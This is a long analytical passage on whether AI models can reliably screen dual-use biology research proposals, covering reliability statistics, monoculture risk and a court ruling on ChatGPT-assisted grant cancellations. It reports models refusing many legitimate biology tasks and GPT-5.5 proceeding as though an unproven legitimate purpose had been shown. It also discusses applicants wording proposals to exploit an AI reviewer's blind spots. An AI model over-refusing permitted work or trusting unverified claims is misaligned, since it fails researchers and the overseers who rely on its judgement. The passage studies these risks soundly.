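In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried the method on papers rather than proposals. They collected 52,713 papers posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a website where biologists publish work before peer review. They searched the titles and abstracts for dangerous agents, techniques and policy terms, using the 2024 US policy and an international export-control list. The search matched 2,361 papers, or 4.5 per cent. They gave the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent of these to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

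GPT-4.1 scored each paper on 17 criteria. Nine covered dual-use research of concern (DURC), three covered pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and five covered technical detail that might help someone misuse the work. The researchers ran each assessment three times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and flagged a paper if its average score on any criterion was at least 3.

They flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers. Of these, 142 were flagged under the pandemic criteria, 114 under the DURC criteria and 53 under the technical-detail criteria, with some flagged under more than one. Sharma and colleagues do not claim that the flagged papers are dangerous. Under their instructions, a paper could score 3 because its methods implied a concern, even if the abstract did not state one.

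The keyword search removed 50,352 papers before the model was run. Like the government's old lists, such a search can miss unlisted dangers. To check for this, the researchers scored 500 randomly chosen papers from those removed, which averaged 0.02 out of 5 across all criteria. Another 500 papers, from a preprint server used mostly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists, averaged 0.001. Papers that passed the search averaged 1.16 when scored by GPT-4.1. The method can therefore distinguish relevant biology from irrelevant papers, but a biosafety committee has the harder job of distinguishing between influenza projects.

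To measure how consistently a model scored the same paper, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha. It compares the disagreement between runs with the disagreement that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if the runs agree perfectly and 0 if they agree no more than by chance. In the version used here, a gap between 0 and 5 counts as more disagreement than a gap between 3 and 4. Krippendorff recommends an alpha of at least 0.80 for reliable conclusions and at least 0.67 for tentative ones.

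Alpha can be much lower than the simple rate of agreement when most papers are harmless. Suppose two runs each flag 10 papers out of 100, and 7 of those papers are flagged by both. The runs agree on 94 papers, but two runs that each flagged 10 at random would agree on about 82. The observed disagreement is 6 per cent and the expected disagreement is 18 per cent, so alpha is 1 − 6/18, or about 0.67. The runs disagree on 6 of the 13 papers that at least one of them flags.

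GPT-4.1's alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.80, depending on the criterion. Eight of the 17 criteria reached 0.67, one of them only after rounding, and none quite reached 0.80 (the highest was 0.797). The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. These are some of the results:

| Criterion | Alpha for GPT-4.1 | Alpha for gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| The pathogen could cause a pandemic | 0.78 | 0.84 |
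| The work deliberately enhances such a pathogen | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| The work makes a pathogen resist treatment | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| The work studies how such a pathogen spreads through the air | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| The paper reveals ways to obtain a dangerous agent | 0.33 | 0.31 |

Both models were more consistent in identifying which pathogen a paper concerned than in judging how much information it revealed. The study reports that gpt-oss-120b reached 0.67 on ten criteria, but its own figures show only five.

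These alphas are for single runs, but the flags used the average of three. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard way to estimate the effect of averaging, averaging three runs would raise a reliability of 0.67 to about 0.86, and one of 0.33 to about 0.60. A university could therefore get more consistent results by paying for more runs.

Running each model more times would not remove the difference between them. On the papers that passed the keyword search, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 1.16 and gpt-oss-120b gave 0.19. At the same threshold, gpt-oss-120b would probably have flagged far fewer papers. Two universities using different models could therefore get very different verdicts, even if each model was fairly consistent. If both models ranked the papers in much the same order, a lower threshold for gpt-oss-120b would remove most of the disagreement, but Sharma and colleagues do not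 report how closely the rankings matched. They also had no large set of expert verdicts for comparison, so nobody can tell which model was more accurate.

### Tests on ethics review and research abstracts

Ethics committees have similar paperwork, and researchers have tested AI on more of it. *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* (Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) describes a Japanese pilot that checked whether ChatGPT could extract the information a committee needs. The researchers used one fictional cancer-drug trial from government training material. They built four specialised assistants and ran each ten times with GPT-4 and ten times with the newer GPT-4o.

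GPT-4o and GPT-4 both extracted the trial's design, risks and benefits accurately in every run. On the trial's objectives and background, GPT-4o was fully accurate in 80 per cent of runs and GPT-4 in 30 per cent, and the other outputs were partly accurate. The researchers rated reproducibility as high on every task, meaning that at least eight out of ten outputs fully or mostly matched the trial documents. This is a second measure of accuracy, because it compares each output with the documents and not with the other outputs.

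The instructions greatly affected consistency. One assistant, told to read two numbered sections of the protocol, listed the same two benefits to participants in all ten runs. GPT-4o, asked only to act as a reviewer and extract the benefits, listed between three and eight. Much of the consistency therefore came from instructions written by people who already knew where to look. Someone writing instructions for all biosafety proposals would not know in advance which paragraph contained the danger.

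Fukataki and colleagues didn't test judgement in the pilot, leaving it for a later phase. One person marked all the outputs, without an agreed set of right answers.

In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) put 60 short medical dilemmas to five newer models, three times each. Every model gave the same yes-or-no answer in all three runs for at least 85 per cent of the dilemmas. Agreement between models was lower. Pairs of models gave the same answer 79 per cent of the time overall, but only 60 per cent of the time on research ethics, which was not clearly better than chance. The 60 per cent figure rests on nine cases, so it could easily be too low or too high.

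Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, was one of the most consistent models tested. It gave the same answers in every run, but only 17 per cent of them were yes, compared with 39 to 44 per cent for the other four models. The dilemmas had no official answers, so Llama's may have been right. But a university that tested only for repeatability would have given Llama a perfect score without finding this difference.

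Models may also agree with each other more than they agree with people. In *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks*, Liu, Sezgin and Youngstrom (2026) gave 160 conference abstracts to ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the same marking guide that 14 senior researchers used. They measured agreement on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The models' agreement with each other ranged from 0.59 to 0.87 across criteria. Each model's agreement with the human reviewers was 0.56 to 0.62 on how well an abstract described its results, but only 0.04 to 0.31 on how important the research was. The human reviewers' own scores varied a lot, so no model could have matched them closely. Still, the gap between models and people was widest where reviewers had to judge value, as a committee does when it weighs a project's benefits.

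Two other studies report accuracy. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse*, GPT-4.1 was about 80 per cent accurate at working out what consent forms said about sharing data. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* describes an automated reviewer of machine-learning papers with a balanced accuracy of 69 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for human reviewers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers, so a reviewer cannot score well by rejecting everything. A verdict counted as correct if it matched other people's decision, so the system was about as good as a human reviewer at predicting what human reviewers would decide, although the human and AI figures come from different sets of papers.

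### Judging biology requests

The test that most resembles biosecurity review is *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026). Fourteen specialists wrote 107 tasks that a biologist might give an AI system. Sixty-one were legitimate analyses adapted from published research, and the other 46 were fictional requests with a hazard that was not obvious at first. In one version of the test, the AI systems judged whether to accept each task and gave a reason, without carrying it out.

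The results, from July 2026, were poor for both hazardous and legitimate tasks. GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok correctly refused only about 15 to 20 per cent of the hazardous tasks, with a refusal counted as correct only if the stated reason matched one that a human reviewer had given. In one set-up, GPT-5.5 itself also refused 20 per cent of the legitimate tasks, and OpenAI's safety filter blocked another 40 per cent before they reached the model.

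Wintermute and colleagues call the findings on the models' own judgement preliminary, because the filters left few verdicts to count. The specialists also designed the hazardous tasks to be hard to spot, whereas many investigators who overlook a danger probably make honest mistakes that are easier to find. Even so, the results do not support letting the models of mid-2026 clear proposals on their own.

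If a biosafety committee used an ordinary commercial model, the supplier's filter might block the proposals that most needed review. According to Anthropic, as of August 2026 virology and toxicology requests to Fable 5 went to a less capable model, so a committee might get its verdict from a weaker system than it had chosen. Anthropic loosens restrictions on some of its models for life scientists who pass its checks, and a committee would probably need a similar arrangement. It would also have to treat any blocked proposal as unreviewed.

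### Expert knowledge and the judgement of risk

Poor verdicts could come from ignorance of biology, but recent models do very well on tests of biological knowledge. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested an early version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with the filters off. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, give specialists' scores on three of the same tests:

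| Test | Specialists | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (practical problems in virology laboratories) | 22.2% | 52.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (common laboratory methods) | 32.5% | 56.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (work on selected human pathogens) | 31.0% | 64.7% |

The questions are hard partly because an answer has to identify every correct statement in a list. Specialists had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could look things up, but could not use AI or ask colleagues. They often answered only some of the questions. GPT-5.5 outscored every specialist who took these tests, although it got nearly half the virology questions wrong.

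These scores support the argument that we should defer to AI because of its expertise. AI may also be good at marking work against a detailed guide. In a preliminary test, Persaud, Lee and colleagues found that an AI grader matched human experts at scoring written laboratory procedures (*Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, 2025).

Test questions have known answers, and marking guides list what a good procedure contains. A reviewer of the bird-vaccine project, however, has to estimate what an altered virus might do, imagine how somebody could misuse the results, and decide whether the harm would be significant. A virologist who is excellent at explaining why a cell culture died may have no idea how the poultry trade would respond to an outbreak.

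SecureBio uses a separate set of 542 prompts to measure how well models distinguish dangerous requests from ordinary biology. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 on the virology test but refused fewer of the harmful prompts. That comparison was unfair because GPT-5.4's result included its safety filters. Refusals are also an imperfect measure of judgement, since a model can recognise a danger and help anyway. In one conversation, GPT-5.5 made its help conditional on a legitimate purpose, then continued as if the user had shown one. An AI reviewer that did this would be trusting the applicant without evidence.

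A committee without a virologist might get less from an AI model than the model's test scores suggest. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with access to several AI models scored 27.7 per cent on the virology test, above the specialists' average. But on most tests, the best model alone outscored the novices using AI.

### What the proposal leaves out

An AI system that reads only the proposal can check whether the equipment suits the virus and whether the proposal contradicts itself, but it has to rely on the applicant's account of the laboratory's condition and the staff's skill. Fukataki and colleagues acknowledge that their tool could not replace site visits or face-to-face meetings.

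Human reviewers can check a proposal's claims for themselves. A biosafety officer may inspect the laboratory, and a colleague may know that its staff skip safety steps. Yet some committees have worked by telephone and email, and many have no full-time employee to follow up a doubtful answer. Nobody seems to have counted how often committee members visit the laboratories they review, or how often a visit changes a decision. Members of the national review body (ITPRB) will mostly have to rely on the file too, so an AI system would be at less of a disadvantage there than at the university.

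Giving the system the university's own records would only partly close the gap. Training records show who attended a course but not whether they learned anything, and a laboratory that hides its accidents will appear to have had none.

### The missing answer key

Measuring a reviewer's accuracy requires knowing the right verdicts. The 2026 policy's standard is what experts expect, so the obvious source is the majority view of an expert panel, but that view can depend on who is on the panel.

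On close cases, a small panel of experts could make an excellent AI reviewer look mediocre. Suppose 60 per cent of all qualified virologists would see a non-trivial chance that the fourth experiment makes the virus resistant. An AI reviewer that perfectly matched the majority view would say there was such a chance. But if the testers picked three virologists at random, at least two would say the opposite about 35 per cent of the time, and the testers would mark the AI wrong. With a panel of 25, the majority would still say the opposite about 15 per cent of the time.

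Past decisions are easier to collect, but they don't show whether committees decided correctly. If committees approve nearly every project, as anecdotal reports suggest, software that approved everything would match their record almost perfectly.

Invented cases avoid this problem because whoever writes them knows where the danger is. But they may not resemble real proposals, and knowing about a hazard does not settle whether the work should go ahead. Wintermute and colleagues say their own test has no single correct answer, since the right level of caution depends on values, laws and who is using the system.

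Laboratory results could provide some evidence of how accurate an AI reviewer's forecasts are. If the reviewer gives many experiments a 5 per cent chance of making a virus resistant, about one in twenty should do so if its forecasts are accurate. This would be a good test of forecasting, but it would leave out forbidden experiments, whose results would remain unknown. It would also not quite test whether the reviewer applies the policy's standard, which is based on what experts expect to happen.

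Disasters are the outcome people care about most, but they are too rare to show how well a reviewer judges proposals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each dangerous project a reviewer misses has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. A reviewer that missed 5 such projects would have a 99.5 per cent chance of seeing no disasters, compared with 95 per cent for one that missed 50. Both would probably have the same record, even though the second missed ten times as many dangerous projects. The same is true of human committees, so a long history without a known catastrophe is weak evidence that they judge well.

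### Ten thousand proposals

Because proposals of concern are rare, even a reviewer with a high accuracy score can also be wrong about most of the proposals it flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 proposals are of concern, and a reviewer is right 95 per cent of the time on both concerning and harmless proposals. It catches 95 of the 100 and misses 5. It also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 harmless proposals, or 495. Only 95 of its 590 flags, or 16 per cent, are right.

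| Imaginary reviewer | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on 95% of both kinds | 95 | 5 | 495 | 16% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 95 | 5 | 99 | 49% |
| Catches 20%, wrongly flags 5% | 20 | 80 | 495 | 4% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | No flags |

The reviewer that approves everything is right about 99 per cent of the proposals, compared with 95 per cent for the first reviewer. A university would therefore learn almost nothing from a supplier that advertised only its product's overall accuracy. The university would need separate miss and false-alarm rates, measured on proposals like its own. If only 10 of the 10,000 proposals were of concern, the first reviewer would still raise about 500 false alarms, and only about 2 per cent of its flags would be right.

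An AI screener could be very useful even if most of its flags were wrong. Suppose investigators had declared all 10,000 proposals free of concern, including the 100 that were not. If the ITPRB audited a quarter of them at random, the most that the 2026 policy allows, it would read 2,500 and expect to find 25 of the 100. The first AI reviewer would flag 590 for it to read, including 95 of the 100. But nobody has shown that an AI system can catch 95 per cent of the real proposals that raise concern. The third reviewer in the table has a catch rate closer to those of GPT-5.5 and Grok on the hazardous tasks. It would find fewer of the 100 than the random audit, though people would have only 515 proposals to read.

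A reviewer's role matters as much as its accuracy. If the first reviewer made the final decisions, it would stop 495 harmless projects along with 95 of concern. A second reviewer, also right 95 per cent of the time, could remove most of those false alarms. Of the 590 flagged proposals, it would keep about 90 of the 95 of concern and only about 25 of the 495 harmless ones, so 78 per cent of the remaining flags would be correct. It would also wrongly clear about five more proposals of concern. This calculation assumes that the two reviewers make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely if both are the same model.

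## What happens when many institutions rely on the same AI reviewer

A second reviewer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If hundreds of universities bought the same AI reviewer, reviews across the country could share the same mistakes. Computer scientists call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a region that plants a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease.

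A failure in a shared AI reviewer could affect every university that uses it at once. The model might have a blind spot, such as underrating the risks of experiments on plant viruses. A faulty update might make it too lenient, or someone might change its instructions to favour one result. An outage would probably matter least, because review by the independent third-party review body can take 90 days anyway. Human committees have blind spots too, but a committee in Ohio that misunderstands plant viruses doesn't affect reviews in Texas.

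A fix to a shared AI reviewer would also reach every university at once. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend monoculture against many of the objections to it. They point out that discrimination in hiring may be easier to find and remove when it comes from a single algorithm.

### One experiment at fifty universities

Suppose 50 universities each receive a proposal for the same dangerous experiment, and every reviewer, human or AI, has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly approving it. On average, 10 universities will approve it (50 × 0.2), whether they use separate committees or one shared AI system. But with the shared system, many universities are more likely to approve it at once.

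If 50 university committees each have an 80 per cent chance of refusing the same experiment, and they make their mistakes independently, the chance that all 50 refuse is 0.8^50, or about 1 in 70,000. At least one approval is therefore almost certain. The number of approvals will be between 5 and 15 about 95 per cent of the time, and the chance of 50 approvals (0.2^50) is practically zero. A shared AI reviewer with the same 80 per cent chance of refusing gives every university the same answer, so there is a 20 per cent chance that all 50 approve the experiment and an 80 per cent chance that none do.

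Real committees are not fully independent, because their members read the same journals and follow the same guidance. Hedden and Raghavan make the same point about hiring managers, who tend to overrate attractive candidates. The middle column below shows what happens if all the committees reach the same verdict on 30 per cent of proposals (an invented figure) because of some shared belief, and judge the rest independently.

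| | 50 independent committees | 50 committees with some shared beliefs | One shared AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong approvals | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one | Over 99.99% | 76% | 20% |
| Chance of at least 20 | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |
| Chance of all 50 | Practically 0 | 6% | 20% |

Which arrangement is safer depends on how the harm grows with the number of approvals. If the main danger is that someone will misuse the published method, one approval may be enough for disaster, even if the other 49 committees refuse. The shared reviewer is then much safer, and to match it, each independent committee would have to cut its chance of a wrong approval from 20 per cent to less than half of 1 per cent.

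If each bad approval adds the same amount of harm, the two arrangements cause the same harm on average. A government might still prefer about ten bad approvals to a one-in-five chance of fifty.

The shared reviewer is worse if harm grows faster than the number of approvals. A country might cope with poultry outbreaks in a few districts but run out of vets and vaccine with dozens at once. If harm rises with the square of the number of approvals, so that 10 approvals do 100 times as much harm as one, the shared reviewer would cause, on average, four to five times as much harm as the independent committees. Even a shared reviewer that wrongly passed the experiment only 5 per cent of the time would cause slightly more harm than committees that did so 20 per cent of the time.

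Accidents can fall between these cases. If each approved experiment had a 1 per cent chance of starting an epidemic, the chance of at least one epidemic would be about 9.5 per cent with independent committees and 7.9 per cent with the shared reviewer. Even one epidemic might be a disaster, but clustering the approvals makes much less difference here because most approved experiments would not cause one.

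The example also assumes that AI and human reviewers are equally accurate, although an AI reviewer might be better or worse. It ignores differences between laboratories and variation between runs of the same model, and because of either, two universities could get different answers. It assumes that no later reviewer checks the approvals and that no applicant learns from a refusal and tries again. Fifty identical proposals are unlikely, though many laboratories may take up a new technique in the same year.

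Monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual goes wrong. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two firms that take turns to hire from the same group of candidates. If both use the same ranking, the second firm may have to hire that ranking's second choice, though an independent ranking would often put someone better at the top. They proved that each firm can have good reason to adopt a more accurate shared algorithm even though the two would make better hires overall by judging separately. Universities don't compete for approvals in this way, so the proof doesn't carry over directly. But it does suggest that review across the country could be worse overall even if each university picks the best AI reviewer for itself.

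### The unilateralist's curse

The near-certainty of at least one approval is an example of what *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any member of a group can go ahead without the others. Each member acts if they estimate that the action would do more good than harm, so the most optimistic member decides for everyone. The larger the group, the further that member's estimate is likely to be above the truth.

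If each of *N* people has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful action to be good, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, each person has about a 16 per cent chance of making this mistake, so in a group of four there is about a 50 per cent chance that someone acts. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased towards action.

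One remedy is for each person to demand stronger evidence before acting. A biosafety committee might ask whether it would still approve a project if it knew that every other committee had refused. Another remedy is to let one member decide for the group. Bostrom and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of letting the tallest person decide. Relying on a single decider, whether the tallest person or a shared AI reviewer, removes the group's tendency to act too often but leaves it with no protection from that decider's mistakes.

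A majority vote is more accurate when the voters make different mistakes. If five independent reviewers each had a 20 per cent chance of passing a dangerous experiment, a majority would pass it only about 6 per cent of the time.

The curse also works in reverse when any one member can block something good. A valuable vaccine study that needs approval from a university, a funder and a national body can be stopped because one of them is too cautious. A shared AI reviewer could block such a study everywhere. If it had a 20 per cent chance of wrongly refusing the study, that would also be the chance that no university ran it. If 50 independent committees each had the same chance of wrongly refusing it, about 40 would approve it.

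Hedden and Raghavan think a similar problem is perhaps the best objection to monoculture. If everyone relies on one algorithm and it underrates something, nobody may ever try it and discover the mistake. They are less worried that a shared algorithm will shut people out of work, because the number of jobs stays the same and somebody has to fill them. This reasoning doesn't apply to biosafety, where a reviewer can refuse every proposal of a certain kind.

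Some people doubt that the unilateralist's curse is harmful. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that much of what people now see as progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have been so hostile to independent thinking that encouraging it helped. For dual-use research, much depends on whether a mistake can be undone. Other scientists can correct a maverick's bad theory after it is published, but they can't make a dangerous method secret again.

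### Whether different models make different mistakes

Universities could avoid relying on one model by using several. How much this would help depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. The mistakes that remain may therefore become more alike as models improve.

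The researchers also simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers choosing at random, fewer than 1 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, in which case rejecting them was not an error.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth can be estimated as

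effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation)

where *k* is the number of judges. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. Adding any number of similar models would not take the total above 2.6. Kohli estimates that panels of people were worth about four to six. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9 per cent of the time.

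Studies on other subjects point the same way:

- **Mathematics:** Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2 per cent of the problems in one test, more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models predicted. That is only 17 problems, so the true rate could be somewhat higher or lower.
- **Law:** In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 per cent of questions, compared with 91 per cent for the best single model.
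- **Forecasting:** *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3.

The forecasting result may matter most because biosafety reviewers have to predict what an experiment could lead to. But none of these studies tested biosafety review, and the comparison with human forecasters uses different questions.

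Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two reviewers will both accept something false:

chance that both are wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the reviewers' error rates and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If each wrongly passes the dangerous experiment 20 per cent of the time, both will pass it 4 per cent of the time if their errors are independent and 20 per cent of the time if their errors are identical. Gorbett and colleagues measured correlations of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, using signals inside the models instead of their written answers. With those correlations, both reviewers would pass the experiment 9.8 per cent of the time if they came from the same family and 8.2 per cent if they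 came from different families. Choosing different families would therefore help a little, but in the researchers' own tests it made no consistent difference, and choosing more accurate models mattered more.

Two models could still be much safer than one if a flag from either sent the proposal to human reviewers. With a correlation of 0.26, this rule would cut misses from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent. If each model also flagged 5 per cent of harmless proposals, with the same correlation between their errors, false alarms would rise to about 8.5 per cent. The disappointing results for majority votes don't count against this rule, because it needs only one model to catch a problem. On the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models was right 98 per cent of the time, even though the majority was often wrong.

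Every proposal would have to go through all the models. Suppose the 50 universities were instead split evenly among five models that made independent mistakes. The chance of 50 wrong approvals would fall almost to zero, but the chance of at least one would rise from 20 to 67 per cent. In Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations, a single shared system that combined many algorithms did best. They say it is unclear whether this would be practical, because somebody has to pay to build and run every algorithm.

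Gorbett and colleagues also suggest a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The operators ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether a change would make a virus more stable and whether it would make it less stable. If a model answers yes to both, at least one answer is wrong. The check doubles the number of questions and can't detect a model that is consistently wrong.

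### Applicants who write for the reviewer

Investigators already adapt their proposals to their readers. Gillum reported that some had used vague language to avoid review under the 2025 executive order. With a shared AI reviewer, wording that worked at one university would work at the others, so investigators would have more reason to look for it and could pass it on more easily. Many applicants would mean no harm, but they would copy a colleague's successful application and might not know that its wording had hidden a danger.

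The 20 per cent in the 50-university example is the chance that a particular experiment happens to fall into the shared reviewer's blind spot. An applicant who knew where the blind spot was could raise that chance to nearly 100 per cent. This could undo the shared reviewer's advantage in cases where one approval is enough for disaster.

Researchers could still manipulate AI review if institutions used different reviewers. Hedden and Raghavan point out that when employers use different algorithms, a job applicant might study just one and apply where it is used. Scientists can rarely move to another university to find a lenient committee, but they can choose which collaborator's university will host an experiment. A combined score from several models would be harder to manipulate, because a trick that fooled one model would change the total less.

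Applicants might also fool the reviewer by accident if they drafted their proposals with AI. When Kim and colleagues used some models to mark others' answers, the markers gave weaker models too much credit because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves. The effect was often larger when both models came from the same company. If a drafting model left a hazard out of the bird-vaccine proposal, a related reviewing model might not notice.

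The operators could keep the reviewer's detailed instructions private and limit how many times anyone can submit a draft, but honest applicants would then find it harder to learn what the review requires or to challenge an unfair refusal. Biosafety staff could also interview a random sample of investigators about what they actually plan to do. This would take staff time, but a rewritten proposal would be less likely to fool someone who could ask questions.

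### Stolen files and dependence on a supplier

A shared reviewer might hold thousands of unpublished proposals in one place, so a thief who broke in would get far more than from one university's files. Its verdicts could be even more sensitive than the proposals, since they would identify the most worrying experiments and explain why they were worrying.

Hosseini and colleagues warn that, without clear contracts, committees cannot be sure that a supplier won't store their applications, train future models on them or let outsiders see them. A university could run the model on its own computers instead, but Hosseini and colleagues note that this takes technical staff, computing power and maintenance, which could use up the savings that made AI attractive. They add that sensitive details can still leak from an internal system through its logs and temporary files. Thieves would also have more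 targets if there were fifty local systems, though each would be smaller, and some would be poorly guarded.

If every university hosted its own copy of the same model, they would all still share its blind spots. Local hosting could even make the review easier to game, because universities would probably have to use a model that anyone can download, and applicants could study it in detail. A secure national system that deleted each proposal after review might be safer, but investigators would have less evidence if a verdict later turned out to be wrong.

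Universities would also depend on whoever supplied the model. The supplier could raise its prices, withdraw the model or change how it behaves. When Anthropic rewrote its biology filter in August 2026, the change affected everyone who used the model through the ordinary service. Hosseini and colleagues also note that someone might hack or corrupt a reviewing model. If committees shared a supplier, one attack could affect all of them.

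A contract could require the supplier to keep one version available for several years. The universities could test each update on past proposals, then introduce it at a few places first. These precautions would cost money and delay improvements, and a model left unchanged for years would have no training on the latest techniques. A backup supplier would protect against withdrawal or an outage, but only if the universities had already tested its model. They would also need to keep enough experienced reviewers to take over, which would limit their savings on staff.

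### Models that refuse to read the proposal

How often a model refuses to answer can depend heavily on which company made it. In *Forbidden Science*, Noever and McKee (2025) put about 500 scientific questions to four models that are now old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73 per cent of them, Grok-2 20 per cent, GPT-3.5-turbo 10 per cent and a Mistral model none. Most of the questions were about controlled drugs, so the results are weak evidence of how models would respond to biology proposals.

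If every university used the same commercial model, its filter would block similar proposals everywhere. A visible refusal is safer than a wrong approval, but people would have to read every blocked proposal. In the test by Wintermute and colleagues, OpenAI's filter stopped 40 per cent of legitimate tasks. A national system that blocked a similar share could stop thousands of proposals.

Giving approved committees a less restricted model would create other problems. Suppliers would have to check who was asking, and a small college might struggle to qualify. Suppliers would also be deciding which public bodies could review dangerous research properly. A model that discusses hazardous biology freely is worth stealing, so the committees would need tighter security. Universities could instead run an unrestricted model themselves, but they would then have to prevent its misuse.

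### A single human body can fail everywhere too

The U.S. Government policy already concentrates some decisions in one body. The ITPRB will make the final recommendation on every potential dangerous gain-of-function project that a federal agency is considering. If its members took "non-trivial likelihood" to mean 20 per cent when most experts would say 5, the same mistake would affect every university's projects. The board will also hold the full risk assessments, which would attract thieves.

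Members of a human review board can at least disagree openly. In 2012 the government's biosecurity advisers split 12 to 6 over Fouchier's bird-flu paper, which publicly showed that the decision was close. The ITPRB must report on its recommendations each year, but the policy does not require it to publish dissenting opinions. An AI system could also report its uncertainty, although several runs of one model are not equivalent to the judgments of 18 people with different backgrounds.

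The ITPRB could also be a good check on a shared AI screener. Suppose the screener wrongly cleared the same experiment at all 50 universities, and the ITPRB then audited a random quarter of the proposals that investigators had declared free of concern. On average it would read 12 or 13 of the 50, and the chance of missing them all would be less than one in a million. If its members recognised the danger in even one, the operators could search for the others and correct the screener. A mistake at a single university would have a 75 per cent chance of escaping the audit, so repeated mistakes are easier to discover, though perhaps only after some experiments have begun. But the policy allows these audits without requiring them, and if the ITPRB used the same AI system to read its sample, the system would probably clear the experiment again.

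## Who sets the standard and answers for the decision

A shared AI reviewer, like a single national board, would apply one standard to every university. Someone would have to write that standard and answer for any mistakes. No court seems to have ruled on AI in biosafety review. The closest case concerns humanities grants that the US government cancelled in 2025 with help from ChatGPT.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

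The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds work such as history books, archives and museum exhibitions. In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge McMahon (2026) described how two employees of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, chose which grants to cancel.

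NEH staff had rated the grants made since January 2021 by how far they seemed to involve diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the president had ordered agencies to stop funding. Justin Fox of DOGE then gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant that the staff had marked "not applicable" and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The reply had to begin with yes or no and give a reason, in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor his colleague, Nate Cavanaugh, read the applications.

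ChatGPT answered yes for a project to preserve old recordings of Boston Pops concerts, on the grounds that sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promotes diversity. It also answered yes for the repair of a Dutch colonial house in Albany. Fox copied the answers into the spreadsheets that DOGE used to pick grants for cancellation. The government could not name one case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT's reason and spared the grant.

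Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. He asked DOGE to spare projects whose stated reason showed no link to DEI, but acknowledged in the same email that it was "your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused, and DOGE sent the cancellation letters with McDonald's name at the bottom.

### What the ruling means for AI review

On 7 May 2026 McMahon held the cancellations unlawful for three reasons. They violated the right to free speech by punishing grant holders for their supposed viewpoints, and the right to equal protection by sorting projects according to characteristics such as race, religion and sex. Congress had also never given DOGE the power to end NEH grants.

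None of this bars agencies from using AI. McMahon also declined to decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts strike down arbitrary agency decisions. The ruling therefore leaves open whether an agency with the proper authority and a lawful aim could cancel grants based on one-line answers from a chatbot.

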